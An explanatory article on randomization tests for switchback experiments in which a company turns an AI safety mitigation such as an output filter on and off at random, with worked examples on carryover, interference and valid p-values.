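# Randomization tests for a safety mitigation switched on and off in a deployed AI model

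## The experiment: switching a mitigation on and off at random

A switchback experiment is a randomized experiment on a whole system over time. The experimenter divides time into periods, randomly switches a change on or off for each period, and compares outcomes with the change on and off. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms use these experiments to test prices and dispatch rules. A company that runs an AI model can use one to learn whether a safety mitigation works on its live service. A mitigation is any change made to reduce harmful outputs, such as a classifier that screens the model's answers, a new system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message), or a rule that routes risky requests to a safer model. The experimenter then uses a randomization test, which is based on the known probabilities of the random assignments, to assess whether chance alone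 could explain the difference between the "on" and "off" periods.

The company could more easily replay old prompts through the model with and without the mitigation, which puts nobody at risk, but a replay holds users' behaviour fixed, and users adapt. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, constructs an example in which one model matches another on routine requests and beats it on difficult ones, yet has a lower success rate with live users (81.1% against 86.65%) because its better answers lead people to attempt harder tasks. Users can also adapt to a mitigation in ways that old prompts don't show. A person whose request fails may reword it, give up, or try something worse.

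### One chat service, twenty coin flips

Take an invented chat service with an output filter, a program that scans each answer before the user sees it and blocks the ones it classes as harmful. Every midnight for 20 days, the company flips a fair coin. Heads, and the filter is on for every user until the next midnight; tails, and it is off for everyone. A grader, human or machine, goes through the outputs that reached users and labels the harmful ones. The number of harmful outputs in a stretch of time is the harm count. (The grader has to work the same way on both kinds of day, or the experiment ends up measuring the grader.)

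Suppose the service records a harm count every hour. Each hour is then a period, the shortest stretch of time with its own outcome. Each day is a block, a run of periods that share one random draw. Twenty blocks of 24 periods make 480 periods, and the schedule is the full sequence of on and off settings across them. Two neighbouring days can both come up heads, so a new draw does not always change the setting. Blocks may differ in length and the coin may be biased, but the company must fix the block boundaries and the odds before the experiment starts.

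### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Using coin flips to switch the filter on and off helps separate its effect from other changes over time. A simpler design would run the service for a while without the filter, then turn it on and compare the two periods. Suppose the filter removes one in five harmful outputs every day, but on day 5 a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safety training, starts to circulate and doubles the harm. The comparison could then mix the jailbreak's effect with the filter's.

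| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm count with filter off | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Harm count with filter on | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Before-and-after schedule | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on |
| One run of coin flips | on | off | off | on | off | on | on | off |

Under the before-and-after schedule, the service averages 100 harmful outputs a day without the filter and 160 with it, so a filter that works appears to increase harmful outputs by 60%. Under the run of coin flips in the last row, the averages are 150 without the filter and 120 with it, which is the true reduction.

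That run happens to put two attack days in each state. Other runs can spread the attack days less evenly, and one run in 256 reproduces the before-and-after schedule exactly. But the coin is as likely to turn the mitigation on during the attack as on any other day. The average difference over all schedules that contain both states is therefore the true 30 a day, as long as one day's setting does not affect the next day's count. The company also knows the probability of every schedule, so it can calculate how often an uneven split would mislead it.

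The same error can just as easily make a filter look better than it is. If there are 60 harmful outputs a day on weekends and 100 on weekdays, a useless filter that goes live on a Saturday seems to cut harm by 40%. A company that turns the filter on in response to bad news also has to deal with regression to the mean. The Health Foundation's *Why before-and-after analyses can give misleading results* (2018) describes this problem in health care, where the value after an unusually high one will often be closer to the average anyway. For the same reason, a filter turned on the morning after a record number of harmful outputs will probably look good.

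Before-and-after comparisons have misled serious researchers. In the 1920s, experimenters at the Hawthorne telephone-equipment plant near Chicago varied the lighting to see how it affected output, and a story spread that every change, even to dimmer light, made people work harder. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, tracked down the original data and found that the plant had made all its lighting changes on Mondays. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose in the same way on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same. An *Emergency Medicine Journal* editorial, *Uncontrolled before-after studies*, describes a medical example. Before-and-after data suggested that clot-dissolving drugs could reduce deaths from cardiac arrest, but randomized data later showed no fall in deaths and more bleeding inside the skull. When individual patients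 can't be randomized, the editorial recommends randomizing periods of time.

Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) tested this directly in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, using traffic data from Netflix. They analysed days on which nothing had changed as if something had. Every before-and-after split produced false effects in most of their metrics, while schedules that switched back and forth produced none. The false effects probably arose because weekends differ from weekdays. The check was small, covering only two network links, but its result agrees with what the arithmetic suggests.

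### Randomizing time or randomizing users

Most online experiments randomize users, giving half the new version and keeping the rest on the old one. That is the better design for many mitigations, but it fails when one user's treatment changes another user's outcome, which statisticians call interference.

Suppose attackers who each hold several accounts cause 100 harmful outputs a day in the invented service. The company filters a random half of the accounts. Each half would normally produce 50 harmful outputs, and the filter blocks 20 of those in its half. The attackers then retry from their unfiltered accounts and succeed. The filtered half ends the day with 30 harmful outputs and the unfiltered half with 70, so the filter seems to cut harm by 57%, even though the total for the service is still 100. If the company filtered every account, the attackers would have no unfiltered accounts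 to retry from, and the total would fall to 60, a true reduction of 40%.

Interference can even reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Spang and colleagues studied a cap on video quality that Netflix had introduced to relieve crowded networks. In a comparison of capped and uncapped sessions on the same link, the cap seemed to lower data speeds by 5%. But speeds were 12% higher on a link where 95% of sessions were capped than on a similar link where 5% were. The cap relieved congestion for both groups on a link, so comparing those groups could not reveal the benefit. Users of an AI service also share resources, such as a team that reviews flagged accounts, and they talk to each other. Li assumes that users' conversations are independent of one another and notes that this assumption fails if users learn from each other.

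*Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, 2020) gives two common reasons to switch a whole system over time. One is interference, and the other is having only a few units to experiment on, with effects that probably differ among them. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) adds two practical reasons. It may be impossible to apply the change to single users, as with an abuse detector that learns from all traffic at once, or the outcome may exist only in aggregate, such as a daily number of complaints not linked to accounts.

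Switching over time also has costs. *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments* (Feng and Bauman, 2022) describes how the delivery company DoorDash chooses between the designs. Switching over time handles interference well, but it cannot show how couriers learn, because no courier gets a consistent experience. Testing a filter this way has the same problem if part of the filter's value is that attackers slowly find out that attacks fail. When the filter is off on half of days on average, attackers learn to try again another day. Feng and Bauman also point out that interference is sometimes too small to matter. A change to flower deliveries might affect 1% of orders, and DoorDash may then prefer to randomize couriers or orders to get a more precise estimate.

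Randomizing by time also has a safety drawback. A company with a million users can leave the filter off for 5% of them and still have 50,000 people to compare with the rest. With 20 daily blocks, 5% is a single day, and nobody has the filter that day. So if the company is worried about bad answers to ordinary users, who hardly affect one another, it should randomize by user. If it is worried about organised attackers who share prompts and hold spare accounts, randomizing by time is more reliable. DoorDash's switchback experiments are a partial compromise. They randomize each combination of region and time window separately, which gives more draws, but this works only if regions have little effect on one another.

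### A million conversations, twenty draws

The main weakness of switching a whole service is that it gives few random assignments, which is easy to miss because there is so much data. If the invented service handles a million conversations in its 20 days, the experiment still contains only 20 random draws. Liu and Zhong make the same point with a ride-hailing platform that tests a fare on 20,000 requests in 20 blocks of 1,000, which gives only 20 independent assignments.

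The same events can affect many of the 50,000 conversations in a day. If a jailbreak spreads on a Tuesday, it raises the harm count for that day, and the coin flip put the whole day in one state. With more conversations, we could measure Tuesday's harm more precisely, but we still wouldn't know what it would have been in the other state. Feng and Bauman therefore base precision on the number of randomized units, not the number of deliveries.

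The company can flip more often, and hourly flips would give 480 draws in the same 20 days. But then much of each hour's harm may carry over from the hour before. This tradeoff between more draws and less carryover recurs throughout the subject.

### What would have happened otherwise

Statisticians analyze such an experiment using potential outcomes. If *w* is a schedule, *Y<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) is the harm count that hour *t* would have under it. Twenty coin flips allow 2<sup>20</sup> schedules, a little over a million, so every hour has that many potential outcomes, though many will be equal. The company sees only one of them for each hour. Bojinov and colleagues treat the potential outcomes as fixed but unknown and the coin flips as the only source of randomness, so nobody has to model how attacks vary over time.

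The notation *Y<sub>t</sub>*(*w*) lets an outcome depend on the whole schedule, which allows for both carryover and anticipation. Carryover is the effect of an earlier on or off assignment on a later outcome. For example, a conversation that went wrong while the filter was off may continue after it comes on. Analysts usually assume that carryover ends after some number of periods, called the carryover horizon *m*. Anticipation is the effect of a future assignment on a present outcome, as when attackers hear that the filter will be off tomorrow and wait. Bojinov and colleagues consider anticipation ruled out when the firm controls the draws and customers do not know what comes next, but Liu and Zhong observe that this no longer holds if a change is announced. Flipping the coin at midnight and telling no one outside the firm is an easy precaution. With hourly periods, no anticipation and *m*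 = 6, the harm count at 9 a.m. depends only on the filter's state in that hour and the six before it.

A null hypothesis is the claim that a test looks for evidence against. "The filter does nothing" turns out to be three different claims.

- The no-effect-at-all null: no schedule would have changed any harm count. The literature calls this a sharp null.
- The no-total-effect null: every period would have the same harm count with the filter always on as with it always off. Mixed schedules may still change things.
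- The average null, a "weak" null: always-on and always-off harm counts are equal on average, though single periods may differ.

Three imaginary filters, each on a Monday and a Tuesday, pull these apart. The pairs in the table are Monday's and Tuesday's harm counts.

| Filter | Off both days | On both days | Off Monday, on Tuesday | Nulls that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 100, 60 | 100, 60 | 100, 60 | All three |
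| Attackers probe the service after any switch | 100, 60 | 100, 60 | 100, 90 | No total effect; average |
| Helps on Monday, hurts on Tuesday | 100, 60 | 90, 70 | 100, 70 | Average only |

The case of the probing attackers matters most for a company's decision. A test of the no-effect-at-all null may correctly reject it for their filter, because switching the filter does change harm counts. But a company that left the filter on for good because of this result would gain nothing. The average null is closest to what most companies want to know, but it is harder to test because it does not specify the harm count in any single hour.

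The p-value is the usual measure of evidence against a null hypothesis. It is the chance, if the null is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Testers conventionally reject the null when the p-value is 0.05 or less. A test's size is the chance that it rejects a true null, and a valid test at this threshold has a size of at most 5%. Its power is the chance that it rejects a false null, which depends on how large the effect is. Suppose a filter removes a fifth of the harm, and the test would reject the null in 60 of 100 repeats of the experiment. The test then has 60% power against that effect, and in the other 40 repeats the company would fail to detect a filter that works.

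With only 20 draws, anything that makes days differ from one another reduces the test's power. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) says that regular cycles, correlated outcomes and other changes launched at the same time all affect how well a switchback design performs. The most predictable of these is seasonality, the regular rise and fall of traffic by hour and weekday. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) reports this pattern in an AI study assistant. Students use it least between about 2 and 5 in the morning and most around 11. Over the week, they use it most on Tuesdays and least on Sundays.

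Harm counts are less predictable when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme values make up much of the total. At 100 harmful outputs a day, the hypothetical service would produce 2,000 over its 20 days. If one automated attacker extracted 5,000 in a single night, that would exceed the total from the rest of the experiment, and whichever state the coin chose for that night would look more dangerous.

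## The basic test: redrawing the on-off schedule

The statistician Ronald Fisher described the simplest randomization test in the 1930s. It tests the no-effect-at-all null, the strictest of the three. This null is strict enough to determine every outcome the company couldn't observe. If a day had 7 harmful outputs with the mitigation off, under this null it would also have had 7 with the mitigation on. The company can therefore calculate the result that every other sequence of coin flips would have produced and check whether its actual result is unusual among them.

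The test has four steps.

1. Before the experiment, choose a statistic, a single number that grows as the mitigation looks more effective. A common choice is the average harm count in off blocks minus the average in on blocks.
2. Run the experiment and compute the statistic for the actual schedule.
3. Leave the harm counts exactly as they are, redraw the schedule with the same block boundaries and the same odds as the real draw, and compute the statistic again.
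4. Do this for every possible schedule. The p-value is the total probability of the schedules whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The actual schedule counts as one of them.

In symbols, if *y* is the list of observed counts, *T* the statistic and P(*w*) the probability of schedule *w*,

*p* = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(*w*) × 1{*T*(*w*, *y*) ≥ *T*(*w*<sub>obs</sub>, *y*)},

where the last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, stress that this number depends on the odds as well as on the list of possible schedules. Two companies with identical schedules and identical counts can get different p-values because one of them used a biased coin.

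### Eight days, two p-values

Suppose a company flips a fair coin each midnight for eight days and gets these results.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | on | off | off | on | on | off | on | off |
| Harm count | 3 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The on-days average 3.5 harmful outputs and the off-days 7.5, a difference of 4. There are 70 ways to choose four on-days out of eight, and with a fair coin they are equally likely. The actual on-days have the four lowest counts, so none of the other 69 schedules gives a difference as large. The p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. (A company that also wants to detect a mitigation that increases harm would count the mirror-image schedule too, which makes the p-value 2/70, or 0.029.)

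But the coin could also have produced three on-days, or six, or none. Eight flips allow 256 schedules, and the company might redraw from all of them. Suppose it also uses a cruder statistic, the total harm across on-days, and treats a low total as evidence that the mitigation works. The observed total is 14. Of the 256 schedules, 50 give a total of 14 or less, so the p-value is 50/256, or about 0.195.

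The same data give strong evidence in one test and almost none in the other, yet both tests are valid.

### Why the test is valid

The proof works for any threshold α, such as 0.05. Suppose the null is true, so the counts stay the same under every schedule. The company would reject under any schedule with a p-value of α or less. Let *w*′ be the schedule with the smallest statistic among these. Its p-value is the total probability of all schedules with a statistic at least as large as its own. Those include every schedule that would lead the company to reject, so the total probability of the rejecting schedules is no greater than the p-value of *w*′, which is at most α. The company drew its actual schedule from this same distribution, so its chance of rejecting wrongly is at most α.

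With few schedules, the true error rate can be well below the threshold. Among the 70 schedules in the example, the smallest possible p-values are 1/70, 2/70 and 4/70. Since 4/70 is 0.057, only two schedules lead to rejection at 0.05, and the true error rate is 2/70, or 2.9%.

The proof makes no assumptions about the harm counts. They can follow a weekly cycle, be similar in neighbouring periods or include one night with 5,000 harmful outputs. Zhang and Zhao (2022) prove a general version in *What is a randomization test?* and note that it requires no assumptions about the sample beyond a known random assignment. Carryover doesn't invalidate the test either, because under this null hypothesis no earlier setting affects any count. The test's limitation is in what we can conclude from a rejection, as the example of the filter with the probing attackers showed.

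Bojinov and Shephard (2017), in *Time series experiments and causal estimands*, worked out the exact test for a single unit followed over time. They applied it to data from AHL Partners, a hedge fund that randomly assigned orders in ten stock-index futures markets to human traders or an algorithm. The test did not require a model of prices, which are hard to model in such markets. Pooling the ten markets, they found that one method, which the fund identified only as "A", had lower trading costs (p = 0.010).

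Their version also allows the odds to change during the experiment, even in response to earlier outcomes, as long as the experimenter knows the odds and they never reach zero or one. At midnight on July 12, 2016, AHL cut the chance of method B from a half to a quarter in three of the markets, so a correct redraw for those markets must change the odds at the same moment. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) goes further by adapting the assignments of several units, such as regions, as data arrive. Its test of the null hypothesis of no effect at all is also valid in small samples when there is no carryover.

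### Conditioning on the number of on-days

The test with 256 schedules did so badly because the total harm on on-days depends mostly on how many on-days there are. Over all 256 schedules, that total averages 22 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so the observed total of 14 is less than one standard deviation below average. Among the 70 schedules with four on-days, the average is also 22, but the standard deviation is only 3.5, so 14 is more than two standard deviations below average. About 85% of the variance over all 256 schedules comes from differences in the number of on-days, which have nothing to do with whether the mitigation works.

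This test gives a p-value below 0.05 only when the on-day total is 7 or less. Only 11 schedules meet that condition, and none has more than two on-days. The schedule with the smallest p-value is the one in which the mitigation is never on, since its on-day total is zero. The test still rejects a true null less than 5% of the time, but because it rejects only for schedules with so few on-days, it has little power to detect a mitigation that works. Adding ten harmful outputs to every day would make the problem worse, raising the p-value from 0.195 to 0.367, while the test with 70 schedules would still give 0.014.

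Comparing the actual schedule only with schedules that share some feature with it is called conditioning. Hennessy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2016), in *A Conditional Randomization Test to Account for Covariate Imbalance in Randomized Experiments*, show why this is valid. The test divides all the schedules into groups, here by number of on-days, and redraws only within the group that contains the actual schedule. By the proof above, the chance of a false rejection within each group is at most α. The overall chance is a weighted average of the groups' chances, so it can't exceed α either.

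Using the difference between the off-day and on-day averages solves much of the same problem without conditioning, because an average doesn't grow just because it includes more days. If the company redraws from all 256 schedules with this statistic, only 7 give a difference at least as large as the actual schedule's, so the p-value is 0.027. This counts the all-on and all-off schedules, which offer no comparison, as showing a difference of zero.

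Conditioning can also correct for an unlucky draw. Hennessy and colleagues describe an experiment on 50 men and 50 women in which chance puts 35 of the men in the treatment group of 50. If men tend to have higher outcomes, the ordinary test has a 5% error rate over all possible draws, but a 20% error rate over draws with this split. Conditioning on the number of treated men brings it back to 5%. In an AI service, chance could similarly switch the mitigation on for an unusually large share of weekends, and the test could condition on the number of weekends with it on.

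The company must define the groups before it sees any outcomes, so that it can't pick the grouping that gives the answer it wants. A group also needs at least 20 equally likely schedules for a p-value of 0.05 to be possible. With one on-day in eight, there are only 8 schedules, so the p-value can't go below 0.125. If a fair coin decides each day, a split at least this uneven occurs in 7% of eight-day experiments.

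If the odds of the mitigation being on differ between blocks, schedules with the same number of on-days are no longer equally likely, so counting them is not enough. Branson and Bind instead draw schedules using the design's actual odds and discard those whose number of on-days differs from that of the schedule actually used.

### Too many schedules to list: the plus-one rule

A computer can go through the million or so schedules of a 20-day experiment with daily flips. Hourly flips over the same 20 days allow 2<sup>480</sup> schedules, far too many to list, so the company has to draw a random sample of them. If it draws *m* schedules from the design and *b* of them have a statistic at least as large as the observed one, the p-value to report is

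*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*m* + 1).

The obvious alternative, *b*/*m*, is a good estimate of the exact p-value but not a valid p-value. Suppose the company draws 999 schedules. Under the null, the actual schedule and the 999 redraws are 1,000 draws from the same distribution, so the actual one is no more likely than any other to rank highest. The chance that it ranks among the top 50 is therefore at most 5%, and the plus-one formula gives a p-value of 0.05 or less exactly when it does. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions and the formal proof, in which the extra one represents the actual assignment, counted along with the random ones.

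Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculated how much the shortcut raises the false positive rate. When there are no ties, testing *b*/*m* at a threshold of 0.05 gives a true rate of 9.5% with 20 redraws and 5.9% with 100. With thousands of redraws, the excess is negligible for a single test, but it matters when there are many tests. In their example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 redraws for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect. A company that tests hundreds of harm categories in dozens of languages could have the same problem.

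Ties also need care, because harm counts are whole numbers and different schedules often give the same statistic. The published algorithms of Bojinov and colleagues and of Bojinov and Shephard leave out the extra one and count only redraws whose statistic exceeds the observed one. In the eight-day example with 70 schedules, this rule gives a p-value of zero however many redraws the company makes, because the observed schedule is the most extreme and no redraw can exceed it. Liu and Zhong count ties and add the one, which is safer.

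The plus-one p-value is slightly too high when the same schedule can be drawn more than once. Phipson and Smyth find that this matters only when there are few distinct schedules, and then the company can list them all. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Randomization Inference*, a guide for field experimenters, recommends thousands or tens of thousands of redraws.

### Redrawing something the company never randomized

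The proof holds only if the schedule is redrawn the same way it was originally drawn, and the easiest mistake is to shuffle the wrong unit. A company that flipped a coin once a day may have a table with one row per conversation, and standard software will then shuffle conversations instead of days.

As an extreme case, suppose that in the 20-day service with daily blocks and hourly counts, every hour within a day has the same count. The 480 hourly counts then contain no more information than 20 daily counts. Shuffling the hours treats them as 480 separate pieces of information, which makes the redrawn differences about five times too small. With ordinary variation between days, a useless filter would show a significant effect in one direction or the other roughly 70% of the time. Real hours within a day are less alike, so the error will usually be smaller, but it can still be large.

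Zhang and Zhao compare different ways of redrawing the assignments in a real trial. Six wards of a Melbourne hospital lost their weekend physiotherapy and similar services, one ward a month, in an order drawn at random from the 720 possible. Redrawing that order, as the design requires, gave a p-value of 0.083 for the simple comparison of patients' length of stay. Shuffling the months in which patients came, or the wards they stayed in, gave 0.0000 to four decimal places. But nobody had randomized patients' months or wards, and stays were getting longer during the trial anyway. The correct redraw still found an effect when the statistic accounted for differences between wards (p = 0.004).

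The redraws must follow any restrictions placed on the original schedule. If the safety team rejects any schedule with more than three off-days in a row and flips again, the redraws must exclude those schedules too. EGAP's guide describes this as simulating only the assignments that would have passed the check. The permitted schedules may form an irregular set, but *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) explains that this is harmless because the actual schedule was drawn at random from that set. An ordinary permutation test can't rely on that random draw, so it may give wrong results with the same set.

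### Schedules that were never random

A fixed alternating schedule can make a useless filter look effective, though some companies may prefer it because it is tidy and guarantees equal time in each state. Suppose a filter is off during the day and on at night for four days, and traffic falls at night. Even if the filter does nothing, all four night blocks may have fewer harmful outputs than any day block. An analyst who then compares this schedule with the 70 ways of choosing four blocks out of eight will get a p-value of 0.014, and will get it again every time the company repeats the experiment with the same schedule.

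If nobody randomized the schedule, redrawing it the way it was chosen always gives the same schedule, so the p-value is always 1. If a single coin flip decides whether to start with on or off, there are two possible schedules, and the p-value can't go below 1/2. Zhang and Zhao call a test that redraws something nobody randomized a "quasi-randomization test". It may use the same arithmetic as a randomization test, but it assumes that the blocks are interchangeable, and day and night blocks are not.

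A random schedule can also stop being random if staff override it. Suppose that, in the example of the eight daily counts, the mitigation is useless and coin flips assign it to days 1, 2, 4 and 8. The on-days and off-days both average 5.5, correctly showing no effect. On day 3, the worst day, staff see an attack under way and switch the mitigation on. If the analyst sorts the days by their actual state, the on-days average 6.2 and the off-days 4.3, so the useless mitigation appears to raise harm by 43%. If staff instead switched a slow filter off during attacks to keep the service running, a useless filter would appear to reduce harm. In either case, the probabilities of the actual states are unknown, so the analyst has no correct way to redraw them.

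### Choosing the statistic after seeing the data

The proof holds for a single statistic that the company would have used whatever the data looked like. An analyst who first checks which average is lower, and only then decides whether to test for a reduction or an increase, doubles the chance of a false alarm. More choices raise that chance further. If the mitigation has no effect on any of five unrelated types of harm, and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%.

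The simplest fix is to write down the statistic in advance. If the company wants to look at five types of harm, it can define the statistic as the strongest of the five results, compute it for the actual schedule and for each redrawn one, and compare the actual value with the redrawn values. This comparison is fair because the strongest of five results is picked for every schedule, real or redrawn. EGAP's guide recommends the same approach for experiments with several outcomes. The company can also choose a statistic suited to heavy-tailed counts, such as one based on ranks, as long as it does so in advance.

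### When staff override the schedule

A responsible company will let its staff turn on a safety mitigation in an emergency, even when the schedule has it off. Bojinov and colleagues assume that the unit always follows its assigned schedule. The test can still be valid without this assumption if the company analyses each block by the state that the coin assigned, regardless of what staff did later. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. The assigned schedule is still random, so the company can redraw it as before.

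Comparing days by assigned state keeps the test valid but reduces its power. In the original eight-day example, suppose staff override the coin and turn the mitigation on for days 3 and 8, the two off-days with the highest counts, and it cuts those counts from 9 and 8 to 5 and 4. The averages by assigned state are now 3.5 for on-days and 5.5 for off-days. The difference falls from 4 to 2, and 5 of the 70 schedules give a difference at least that large, so the p-value rises from 0.014 to 0.071. *Almost exact Mendelian randomization* (2022) makes the same point with an imaginary drug trial, in which the patients with the highest outcomes shift from the treatment to the control and comparing patients by assignment understates the drug's effect.

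A hospital trial shows how trying to recover the lost effect by other means can lead to contradictory conclusions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization inference for stepped-wedge designs with noncompliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which 11 hospitals began, at randomly ordered times, to order palliative care for seriously ill patients by default. Doctors could cancel the order. About 44% of patients with a default order received a consultation, against 17% of those without one. The original analysts found no significant effect of the default on length of stay, but they did find a significant reduction when they estimated the effect of the care itself. These conclusions conflict because the effect of the care is the effect of the default divided by the share of patients whose care the default changed, so if one is zero, the other is too. Zhang and colleagues built a procedure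 that can reject the hypothesis that the care has no effect only if it also rejects the hypothesis that the default has no effect. Under this procedure, the estimated effect of the care was no longer significant.

A company should therefore run the intention-to-treat test first. A rejection shows that the assigned schedule affected harm. To attribute that effect to the mitigation, the schedule must have affected the harm counts only through the mitigation. This condition fails if reviewers ban more accounts on days when they know the mitigation is scheduled to be off. Keeping the schedule from reviewers would help prevent this.

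Staff can also decide before the midnight coin flip that the next day is too dangerous to randomize, leave the mitigation on for that day, and keep it on in every redraw. The test is still valid under the null of no effect at all, as long as they base the decision on things like recent harm and not on which earlier days were on. Under that null, recent harm would have been the same whatever the earlier coin flips had been.

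## The conditional test: when effects outlast a switch

The basic test checks the no-effect-at-all null. To decide whether to leave a filter on permanently, a company needs to test the no-total-effect null, which compares always on with always off. The two nulls are equivalent if each period's count depends only on that period's own setting. If effects carry over into later periods, the nulls differ, and the basic test can give the wrong answer about permanent use.

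### Two misleading filters

Suppose a company flips a fair coin every midnight to set a filter on or off, and each day's harm count depends on the filter's setting that day and the day before. The table gives the counts for two invented filters.

| Yesterday, today | off, off | on, on | off, on | on, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that users get around | 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Filter with lingering protection | 10 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

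The first filter blocks the usual wordings of harmful requests, so the daily harm count falls from 10 to 4 on the day it is switched on. By the next day users have found new wordings, and the count is back to 10. Half of on-days follow an off-day, so on-days average 7 and off-days average 10. A company that left the filter on would gain nothing after the first day, despite the apparent 30% reduction in harm.

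The basic test will almost always reject here. Suppose a 20-day experiment has ten on-days and the filter was off beforehand. The first day of each unbroken run of on-days has a count of 4, and every other day has a count of 10. When the company draws another schedule with ten on-days, the counts stay on their original days, so the low counts usually end up spread over both states. If there are four low counts, the chance that all four fall on on-days is only 4.3%, and the company rejects. Of all the schedules with ten on-days, 97% have at least four runs of on-days, and therefore at least four low counts.

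These rejections are correct for the null of no effect at all, but the same procedure wrongly rejects the null of no total effect 97% of the time instead of 5%. The basic test also rejects this null too often in Liu and Zhong's simulations.

The second filter has the opposite problem. After it goes off, attackers who failed the day before stay away for a day, and after it comes on, harmful conversations that had already begun continue for a day. On-days average 5.5 and off-days 8.5, a difference of 3. The true reduction is 6, from 10 with the filter always off to 4 with it always on. Because carryover halves the measured difference, the test is less likely to detect the effect, and the company may abandon a filter that works.

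Comparing only days that have the same setting as the day before gives the right answer for both filters, 10 against 10 for the first and 10 against 4 for the second. Getting a valid p-value for this comparison is harder.

### A null that determines only some counts

The no-total-effect null determines far fewer counts than the no-effect-at-all null, which determines them all. Under the no-total-effect null, a day that had 10 harmful outputs with the filter on that day and the day before would also have had 10 with the filter off on both days. The null doesn't determine what the count would have been if the filter had just come on. Zhang and Zhao call such a null "partially sharp". With a carryover horizon of one day, a day has four possible recent histories, and the null equates the counts under two of them. With hourly periods and a horizon of six hours, there are 128 possible histories,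 and the null still equates the counts under only two.

A fresh set of coin flips would give many days a mixed history, and the company can't work out what their counts would have been. It could leave those days out of each redraw, but the resulting p-value might not be valid. Zhong (2025) explains why in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*. The actual result uses every day with an unmixed history under the actual schedule, but a redrawn result can use only those days whose history is also unmixed under the redrawn schedule. Because the two results use different sets of days, they may follow different distributions even when the null is true.

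### Redrawing whole sections

Liu and Zhong's test (version of September 20, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing only redraws that leave the usable periods unchanged. It relies on three assumptions.

- The company fixes the block boundaries and the odds in advance and draws each block independently. Every block has some chance of being on and some chance of being off.
- There is no anticipation. Two schedules that agree up to and including period *t* give the same count in period *t*.
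- Carryover ends after *m* periods. Changing an assignment more than *m* periods back makes no difference to the current count if all later assignments stay the same.

The assumptions about anticipation and carryover together mean that the count in period *t* depends only on the assignments in periods *t* − *m* to *t*. The null is then

*Y<sub>t</sub>*(1, …, 1) = *Y<sub>t</sub>*(0, …, 0) for every *t* from *m* + 1 onwards,

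where 1 stands for on and 0 for off. The test has four steps.

1. Before the experiment, choose *m* and the statistic, and group adjacent blocks into sections of at least *m* + 1 periods each.
2. After the experiment, keep only the sections in which the setting never changed. If there are none, report a p-value of 1.
3. Ignore the first *m* periods of each kept section. The rest are the focal periods, and the statistic uses only their counts.
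4. Redraw each kept section as a whole, making it all on or all off, and leave every other assignment as it was. Recompute the statistic each time, and calculate the p-value with the plus-one rule.

The redraw in step 4 needs the right odds. If *q<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that block *k* is on, the probability of making kept section *j* all on is

*r<sub>j</sub>* = Π *q<sub>k</sub>* / (Π *q<sub>k</sub>* + Π (1 − *q<sub>k</sub>*)),

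where the products run over the blocks in the section. With fair coins this is always a half. Biased coins make it more extreme than the odds for a single block. If a cautious company keeps the mitigation on in 80% of blocks, a kept section of two blocks is on with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

Many statistics would be valid. Liu and Zhong suggest one that, with the sign reversed so that larger values mean less harm with the mitigation on, is

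*T* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>j</sub> *n<sub>j</sub>* [(1 − *Z<sub>j</sub>*) *Ȳ<sub>j</sub>* / (1 − *r<sub>j</sub>*) − *Z<sub>j</sub>* *Ȳ<sub>j</sub>* / *r<sub>j</sub>*].

Here *Z<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if section *j* is on and 0 if it is off, *Ȳ<sub>j</sub>* is its average count over its *n<sub>j</sub>* focal periods, and *N* is the total number of focal periods. Dividing by the probabilities gives more weight to sections in the less likely state. For a given set of kept sections, the average of the statistic over the redraws equals the true average reduction in the focal periods.

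### Sixteen days, eight sections

Suppose a company flips a fair coin each midnight for 16 days and assumes that carryover lasts one day. It groups the days into eight two-day sections in advance.

| Section | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | on, on | off, off | on, off | off, off | on, on | off, on | on, on | off, off |
| Harm count on second day | 4 | 9 | not used | 8 | 5 | not used | 3 | 10 |

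Sections 3 and 6 are mixed, so the company keeps the other six. The second day of each is a focal period. The three on-sections average 4 harmful outputs and the three off-sections average 9, a difference of 5. There are 20 equally likely ways to choose three on-sections out of six, and the actual choice has the three lowest counts, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This is just low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. The calculation fixes the number of on-sections at three, just as the test with 70 schedules fixed the number of on-days at four.

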